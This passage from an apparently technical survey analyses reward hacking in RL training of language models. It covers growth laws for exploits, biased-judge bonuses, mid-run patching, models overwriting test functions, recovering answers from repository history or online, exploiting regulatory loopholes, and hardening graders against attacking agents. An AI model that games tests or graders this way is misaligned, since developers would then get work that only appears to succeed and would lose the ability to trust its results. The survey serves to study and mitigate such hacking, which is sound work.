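They also tested partial credit on a real language model without any exploit, training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only if the response met both. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit sometimes led it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the starting rates were similar, both rewards tended to work. But in some uneven pairs, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so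 starting rates alone don't determine which works better.

In Huang and colleagues' theory of multi-step problems, spacing the problem lengths closely shortens the wait before progress on each new length, but the bound on the time from 1% to 99% success at a given length is the same for close and wide spacing. If exploits behave similarly, a series of closely spaced partial hacks could replace one long wait with several short ones, while the rate of each hack still rises abruptly.

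### Partial credit for honest work

Designers usually add partial credit to help a model learn the task, but it can create new exploits. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a graded reward for a calculus problem whose answer is 117. The correct answer earns 1, a known near miss of 118 earns 0.6, and other responses earn a score for their progress. The graded reward helped models that almost never solved the problem at first. But policies trained on such rewards often collect extra credit by repeating early steps, so the scheme includes a penalty for repetition.

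Partial credit can also slow an exploit that already earns full reward, because honest attempts then compete with it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems in which it could overwrite the test function. They compared a reward for passing every test with one proportional to the number of tests passed, using ten random seeds for each setup. Exploiting responses began to outnumber correct ones slightly later with the graded reward, but the difference was not statistically significant.

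Under the graded reward, hacks took longer to become dominant after the first one appeared, but the first one appeared no later. Wong and colleagues found that the first 50 hacks received smaller advantages on average, which they attribute to partly correct programs raising the mean reward.

To see how large this effect could be, suppose one program in a group of 16 rollouts hacks the tests and earns 3.5, while the other 15 compile but fail and earn 0.5 each. The hack's advantage is 3.87. If the other 15 also get partial credit averaging 30% of the 3 points for passing all tests, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the hack's advantage falls to 1.95. Halving the advantage would roughly double the time the exploit needs to grow, so partial credit probably had a smaller effect in the actual runs. Hacking eventually reached nearly the same level with either reward.

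### A fixed bonus on top of a graded score

In the biased-judge runs of Wang and colleagues, the task reward is graded but the hack's payment is fixed. Their environment, CHERRL, uses one judge to score each response against a list of criteria and another to check for a planted bias. The training reward for Qwen3-4B was

$$r=r_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is the first judge's score, between 0 and 1, and $b$ is 1 if the response shows the bias and 0 otherwise. The four biases favored certain words, a particular format, a tone with blessing phrases, and self-praise. Wang and colleagues tried each one on VerInstruct, a data set of instructions to follow, and on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, for a total of eight runs. As in the keyword runs, a response can do the task well and collect the bonus too.

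Some answers contain the favored words or format anyway, so a few occurrences don't show that hacking has begun. Wang and colleagues therefore require two signals:

- The reward gap is the average difference between the training reward and the clean score over all responses.
- The shortcut prevalence is the share of high-scoring responses that match a text pattern for the bias. High-scoring means a training reward of at least 0.99.

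They smooth both signals over five steps and combine three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for the prevalence (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). For each of the 12 combinations, they find the first step at which both signals pass their thresholds. They take the most common of these steps as the onset, choosing the earlier one in a tie, and use the earliest and latest as an interval around it. With a bonus of 0.5, the gap thresholds correspond to 16%, 20% and 24% of responses getting the bonus. This method therefore places the onset earlier in a takeover than the 50% threshold used for the keyword runs.

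| Data set | Bias | Onset | Interval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

A narrow interval means the bias rose quickly past all the thresholds. On HealthBench, self-praise took five times as long as the word bias to reach onset, but its interval was only two steps wider. This fits the growth laws, in which a rarer exploit has a later onset but then takes over just as quickly.

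The other two settings, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, never showed hacking. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare in their data sets and that hacking might appear with much longer training. This explanation matches the simple models, but nobody has extended the runs to check.

### Biases that travel with good work

The odds ratio in the table is the odds that a successful response shows the bias, divided by the same odds for an unsuccessful one. Wang and colleagues used responses from the first 60 steps and counted a clean score above 0.5 as success. A ratio of 1 means no association between the bias and success, and the 0.53 for self-praise means the odds of self-praise were about half as high among successful responses.

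Within each data set, onset was earlier when the odds ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a bias accompanies good work, training reinforces both. This resembles the genetic hitchhiking in the "Tuesday" run, except that here the exploit itself would be the hitchhiker.

The odds ratios suggest a weaker version of this idea. The two highest are 1.02 and 1.09, so those biases had almost no association with success. The main contrast is therefore between biases that were about equally common in good and poor responses and self-praise, which was clearly more common in poor responses and was held back by that association.

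Tests after training also suggest that self-praise is associated with worse work. On HealthBench, the starting model scored 42.8 and a model trained without any bonus scored 47.4. Models trained with the word and tone bonuses scored 44.4 and 43.2, so they improved only slightly. The model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, below the starting model.

Hitchhiking still seems too weak to explain most of the difference in timing. Suppose half of the responses without the bias succeed, and success raises the clean score by 0.5. An odds ratio of 0.53 then means that 35% of the responses with the bias succeed, which lowers the reward gap between responses with and without it from 0.50 to 0.42. An odds ratio of 1.09 raises the gap to 0.51. If both biases started at the same rate, a gap about a fifth larger would bring onset forward by less than a fifth. On VerInstruct, though, onset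 came at step 116 for the word bias and at step 478 for self-praise. Different initial rates, which the odds ratio doesn't measure, could account for much of the rest.

The correlation also rests on only six runs, three per data set, and leaves out the two settings where hacking never occurred. If odds ratios and onsets were unrelated, both sets of three would fall in this order by chance one time in 36.

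The 60-step window is also a problem because it ends just eight steps before the tone bias reaches onset. If training makes both the bias and successful responses more common over those steps, pooling them produces a positive association even if the two are unrelated within each step. This would inflate the odds ratio most for biases that take off early, which is the pattern Wang and colleagues report. When they used only the first 30 steps, the odds ratio for the HealthBench word bias fell from 0.91 to 0.78, and the ratio for the VerInstruct format bias rose from 0.86 to 1.01. The format bias then had the higher ratio of the two, even though its onset was much later.

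### Bonus size and the slow rise of the format bias

Wang and colleagues repeated these two settings with smaller and larger bonuses. The odds ratios below again come from the first 60 steps.

| Setting | Bonus | Odds ratio | Onset | Step at 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, words | 0.3 | 0.79 | 133 | 139 |
| HealthBench, words | 0.5 | 0.91 | 91 | 93 |
| HealthBench, words | 1.0 | 0.87 | 70 | 80 |
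| VerInstruct, format | 0.3 | 0.88 | 316 | 171 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.5 | 0.86 | 301 | 171 |
| VerInstruct, format | 1.0 | 0.95 | 262 | 169 |

They conclude that the link between odds ratio and onset holds for every bonus size, but the table doesn't support this. With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the format bias has the higher odds ratio but the later onset. The two settings use different data sets, which may make their odds ratios hard to compare, but that would also make the agreement at 0.5 weaker evidence for the link.

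A larger bonus made the word bias spread sooner, though not in proportion. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the time to 20% prevalence from 139 steps to 80. The rise from 20% to 60% took 29 steps with a bonus of 0.3, 18 with 0.5 and 20 with 1.0. GRPO's division by the standard deviation could explain why raising the bonus from 0.5 to 1.0 didn't make this rise faster. Once many responses contain the bias, a large bonus accounts for most of the spread in rewards, so increasing it also increases the divisor.

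The format bias, which rewards a rigid three-part structure, rose far more slowly. Its prevalence took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% at every bonus size. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the format being hard to produce. When they asked Qwen3-4B for each bias directly, it produced the format in only 66% of 300 attempts, compared with 95% for self-praise, 99% for the tone and 100% for the words. The model may therefore have to get better at this exploit with practice.

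Failed attempts alone can't explain such a slow rise. If a third of attempts fail, the average bonus per attempt falls by only a third, but with the standard bonus of 0.5, the log-odds of the format rose about 25 times more slowly than those of the HealthBench word bias.

The bonus also hardly affected how soon the format became common. The format reached 20% prevalence at about step 170 in all three runs, whereas the simple models predict faster growth with a larger bonus. The onset did move from step 316 to 262, but this could be because onset is defined by the reward gap. That gap equals the bonus times the share of responses that receive it, so if the thresholds stayed the same, a larger bonus would bring the gap to them at a lower share. Part of the format's increase may be unrelated to the bonus, for instance if ordinary training on VerInstruct favors structured answers. Wang and colleagues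 also trained a model on VerInstruct without any bonus, and counting three-part responses in that run would test this explanation.

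## Environments that are patched while training goes on

All three growth laws assume that the grader gives an exploit the same reward at every step, but developers of real models often change the reward partway through training. *SimHack* describes the usual routine as a loop in which researchers look for hacking in the rollouts, intervene to stop it, and watch for new hacking. Restarting after each discovery would waste the training already done, so the policy often keeps training with whatever it learned from the flawed grader still in its weights.

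Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Its automated tools review environments before and during runs, and people then judge the ones flagged. Exploits and setup errors were accumulating faster than the company could remove or repair them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month, and during the freeze it flagged more than 10% of them for problems ranging from reward hacks to broken tasks. Human reviewers had also dismissed some flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. In a later post about its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic repeated that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

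### Two exploits and one patch

Suppose exploits A and B earn the same reward, giving each a selection coefficient of 0.1 over ordinary behavior, and A starts at 1% of rollouts and B at 0.01%. (These figures are illustrative, not measured.) Under the replicator equation, A and B keep their ratio of 100 to 1 while both gain on ordinary behavior, so by the time A has taken over, B has risen to about 1%. If the developers then patch A so that it earns no more reward than ordinary behavior, B needs about 46 steps to reach half of rollouts, compared with about 92 from its original 0.01%.

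| When the developers patch A | B's share at that point | Steps from patch until B reaches half | Steps from start of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 0.01% | 92 | 92 |
| Step 46, with A at 50% | 0.5% | 53 | 99 |
| Step 92, with A at 98% | 1% | 46 | 138 |

The last column shows that A never makes B's takeover happen earlier in the run. A only shortens the time between the patch and the next takeover, which is the time developers have to find B. That time also depends on how far the patch lowers A's reward. If A drops below ordinary behavior by the same margin that B is above it, B gains on A twice as fast and reaches half about 24 steps after a patch at step 92.

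Rolling back the weights removes B's head start. In the example, returning to step 0 when the environment is patched puts B back at 0.01% and restores the full 92-step delay, but it also discards any legitimate learning from the steps before the patch. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking. For example, the model had gamed a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The company changed the environments and resumed training from a checkpoint that predated the behavior.

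### When the first exploit crowds out the second

B's head start depends on the growth law. Under the plain gradient, the policy samples A a hundred times as often as B, so A's logit rises much faster. B's share grows at first because ordinary behavior loses probability, and it peaks at about 0.05% when A reaches 50%. It then falls back to 0.01% when A reaches 99%, and to 0.003% when A reaches 99.9%.

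The delay under this law is roughly proportional to one over B's share. After a patch at the halfway point, B needs about a quarter of its original time. After a patch at 99%, it needs about as long as it would have needed at the start of training, and after a patch at 99.9%, three times as long. Sampling makes this worse. With 256 rollouts per step, B appears two or three times per step when its share is 1%, but only about once in 120 steps when its share is 0.003%. If training narrows the policy further, B can go unsampled for the rest of the run.

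A penalty for drifting from the starting model would preserve B's head start. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that equally rewarded responses keep the odds they had in the starting model at the optimum of such a penalized objective. Much current training uses little or no such penalty.

Shared parameters can shift the outcome in either direction. Let $c$ be the fraction of each exploit's push that reaches the other, as in the two-prompt example. The table uses the plain gradient and assumes the patch comes when A outnumbers ordinary behavior 99 to 1.

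| Sharing $c$ between A and B | B's share at the patch | Time until B reaches half |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.001% | about 66,000 |
| 0 | 0.01% | about 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | about 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.6% | about 1,700 |
| 1 | 1% | never |

Before the patch, positive sharing raises B along with A. After the patch, the update lowers A whenever a higher-reward B appears in the same group, and sharing then lowers B as well. At $c=1$ the two effects on B cancel almost completely, and B can never displace A because their logits always move together. The second takeover therefore happens soonest when sharing is strong but incomplete. Two ways of tampering with the same test are probably close to that case, while flattery and test tampering have less in common.

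Standing variation is the population-genetic term for variants already present when an environment changes. Adaptation from standing variation tends to be faster than adaptation that depends on a new mutation. In the threespine stickleback, a well-known case, marine populations carry a rare gene variant that reduces the fish's armor plates, and this variant has spread repeatedly in populations that colonized fresh water. B plays the same role after a patch, except that B already earned full reward before the patch, whereas the low-armor variant brings little benefit at sea. How common B is when the patch arrives therefore depends on how training changes the frequency of a rare exploit that earns high reward, and the growth laws give different results for this.

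### Seventy-two rule systems with a growing list of patches

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) made patching part of the training loop. The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, writes plans for someone acting under a set of rules, such as a traveler buying airline tickets, and is scored on the outcome. Of the 72 simulated environments, 32 use real regulations without the amendments that later closed their loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those 20 in invented worlds. Training on each environment runs for ten iterations.

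1. The policy reads the rules, the scoring criteria and all patches so far, and writes six plans.
2. A second language model translates each plan into actions and computes its outcome score.
3. A plan that violates a patch earns nothing. A valid plan earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 for its rank among the six.
4. Every successful loophole becomes a new rule in plain language, which the policy sees in its next prompt.

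A successful plan earns less reward the second time, even without a patch, because it no longer beats the record. The policy can also read every patch and write plans that get around it, which it couldn't do if developers silently repaired a grader.

On the real regulations, training found loopholes that matched 61% of the historical amendments. Sixty plans sampled from the untrained policy, without any patches, matched 54%. Most of what training found was therefore probably within the policy's reach from the start, as standing variation would be. EvoPrompt, a prompt-evolution method that leaves the weights unchanged and has a language model combine and mutate the best plans so far, matched 53%. Of its plans, 79% matched a historical amendment, compared with 91% of the trained policy's.

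Liu and colleagues then pooled the loopholes from all methods and closed the most common one in each of five rounds. The loopholes that reinforcement learning found survived markedly longer than EvoPrompt's, although a loophole from either method needed a similar number of separate patches. Reinforcement learning had no such advantage on planted loopholes, where it matched 52% of the patches in both sets, while EvoPrompt matched 52% in one and 59% in the other.

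In a test with three of the real regulations, lowering the sampling temperature to 0.3 made the plans less varied and reduced the share of matched amendments from 70% to 57%. Raising the temperature to 1.5 increased the share to 80%. This fits the idea that a narrower policy finds fewer new loopholes, although three regulations are a small sample.

### From 10 to 100 iterations

Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 iterations in five environments.

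| Environment | Loopholes found | Patches added | Iteration with the best score | Valid plans in the last iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |

In three of the five environments, the best score came by iteration 12, but new loopholes kept accumulating until the end. Later plans often scored lower but used the same mechanism, reworded to comply with the patches. Liu and colleagues saw this in the drug-patent and credit-card environments, and they attribute it to patches that forbid a visible way of earning points without removing what makes it possible.

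The paper doesn't report how many of the 219 loopholes were reworded versions of earlier ones, so the total is a poor estimate of how many separate flaws the rules had. The last column is also hard to interpret. With six plans per iteration, 17% is one valid plan, and zero out of six is compatible with a true rate of valid plans of up to about 40%. The patches may have closed most of the loopholes by then, or complying with dozens of rules at once may have become too difficult. If all six plans are invalid, they all earn zero and the policy learns nothing from that iteration.

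The experiment measures whether the policy finds loopholes, not whether exploiting them comes to dominate its behavior, because one successful plan among six counts as a loophole and triggers a patch before the policy has had much chance to repeat it.

### Removing a mechanism or one expression of it

Coding environments show the same difference between patching an exploit's mechanism and patching one expression of it. In many of them, the model repairs a real software project, and its copy may still contain the project's later history, including the correct repair. *AuraForge* (2026) first hid only the history entries that contained the answer, but agents kept exploiting the rest, so the final version removes the entire history. *Maco-RL* (2026) found that models also recovered answers from leftover copies elsewhere in the environment, and its environments now omit those copies too.

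The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) says that in later stages of reinforcement learning, agents found many new ways to reach the answers online despite the standard protections. The Qwen team couldn't cut off the network, because agents need it to install software, so it added a broader rule that blocks a whole class of commands. This rule still targets expressions of the exploit, but it covers many more of them at once. After the team added it, a manual inspection of rollouts found almost no hacking.

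In the two-exploit example, different expressions of one mechanism would share many parameters, so training that reinforced one would also have made the others much more likely. A narrow patch would leave those others in place, while removing the mechanism lowers the reward of all of them. Some developers therefore test a patch by attacking the environment again. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes auditing environments throughout training and rerunning an attacking agent on the repaired versions.

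### What is known about the second delay

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) changed the reward during a run without telling the policy. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on clinical counseling and, separately, on creative writing, using a reward model trained on human preferences. Every five steps, another language model examined 32 rollouts and could add one penalty for a suspicious pattern. A judge then subtracted 0.5 from a response's reward for each penalized pattern it contained.

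Without penalties, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With the method, it rose the same way until a penalty for it took effect. The most common patterns became much rarer once penalized but persisted at low rates until the end, while several rarer ones disappeared within a few steps. The counseling run collected 20 penalties. On an outside benchmark of counseling quality, the policy trained with penalties finished at 3.80 and the one trained without them at 3.37.

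Such a system reacts only after an exploit has begun to spread. To be caught, a pattern had to appear in at least two of the 16 prompt groups in the sample. If its occurrences are independent, it must be in about 5% of rollouts for a single inspection to have a 50% chance of catching it.

Baldo and colleagues also used the exploits they had collected to retrain the reward model, adding about 15,000 comparisons to the original 30,000. A policy trained on the new reward model still hacked it, mostly in different ways. These runs can't show one exploit replacing another as in the A and B example, because a reply can begin with "Okay" and contain several other patterns too, so penalizing one pattern doesn't free up probability for another.

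No published study has compared how long a second exploit takes to become dominant after a mid-run patch with how long it would have taken without the first exploit. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts a case at OpenAI in which models found a new exploit within days of a patch, but this anecdote includes no such comparison. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* came closest, with an experiment that stopped rewarding two of three flaws and kept rewarding the third, but it had no control run without the earlier hacking.

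A test could plant two exploits with known starting rates and patch the more common one at the start, when it reaches 50%, or long after it has taken over. Lyu and colleagues' runs with one family blocked from the first step already provide the first condition. The replicator equation predicts that the wait between the patch and the second exploit is shortest when the patch comes latest, while the plain gradient without sharing predicts that it is longest then, so even a small experiment could distinguish them.

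### How many repairs a grader needs

Another line of work repairs graders before training. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to attack a grader, a second to repair the flaw, and a solver to check that honest solutions still pass. The next attack targets the repaired version. A successor, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), first moves the grader into a workspace that the agent can't modify, then runs up to 15 rounds of repair. GPT-5.6-Luna hardened 102 command-line tasks, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, then tried to cheat on them. The table gives the share of its attempts that succeeded.

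| State of the grader | Attacker can't read the grader | Attacker can read the grader | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Separate workspace only | 30% | 96% | 94% |
| After 2 rounds | 18% | 77% | 93% |
| After 5 rounds | 13% | 73% | 92% |
| After 10 rounds | 13% | 67% | 92% |
| After 15 rounds | 12% | 63% | 91% |

Much of the improvement came in the first two rounds, and 15 rounds were not enough to stop an attacker that could read the grader. Repeated repairs still worked better than a single large one. When the fixer collected up to 15 attacks before making one repair under the same checks, the attacker with access to the grader succeeded 83% of the time. Some flaws become visible only after an earlier repair. One GPU programming task needed five successive repairs before three consecutive attacks failed.

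Zeng and colleagues tested whether the repairs generalize by using publicly known exploits that were not part of the hardening process. The separate workspace, which removes the agent's access to the grader, cut the exploits' success rate from 95% to 18%, and adding the repairs lowered it to 5%. With the repairs alone, the rate was still 82%, so removing access to the grader was far more effective than fixing individual exploits.

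The earlier loop by Zhong and colleagues reduced the success rate of known exploits from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, where all tasks share one grader, so a repair found on one task protects the rest. On Terminal Bench, whose tasks have less in common, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%. Some tasks in Terminal Bench and similar collections have several unrelated flaws, so fixing one leaves the others open.

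The attackers in these studies followed instructions to cheat, and their weights never changed. Zeng and colleagues leave use during reinforcement learning to future work. The growth laws start from values far below a 12% success rate, so if a policy in training tried such attacks regularly, the ones that worked could quickly become dominant.

The number of patches can also overstate how much developers have repaired. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found that 62% of the repair tests written by a language model rejected the known correct solution. A judge model counted seven flawed tasks as repaired, but running the tests showed that only one was. Keeping only tests that accept the correct solution and reject the wrong one worked much better, and produced a valid test for 290 of 324 wrong solutions in one training set. Without that check, a patch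 can make hacking worse by rejecting honest solutions while missing the exploit, which increases the exploit's reward advantage.
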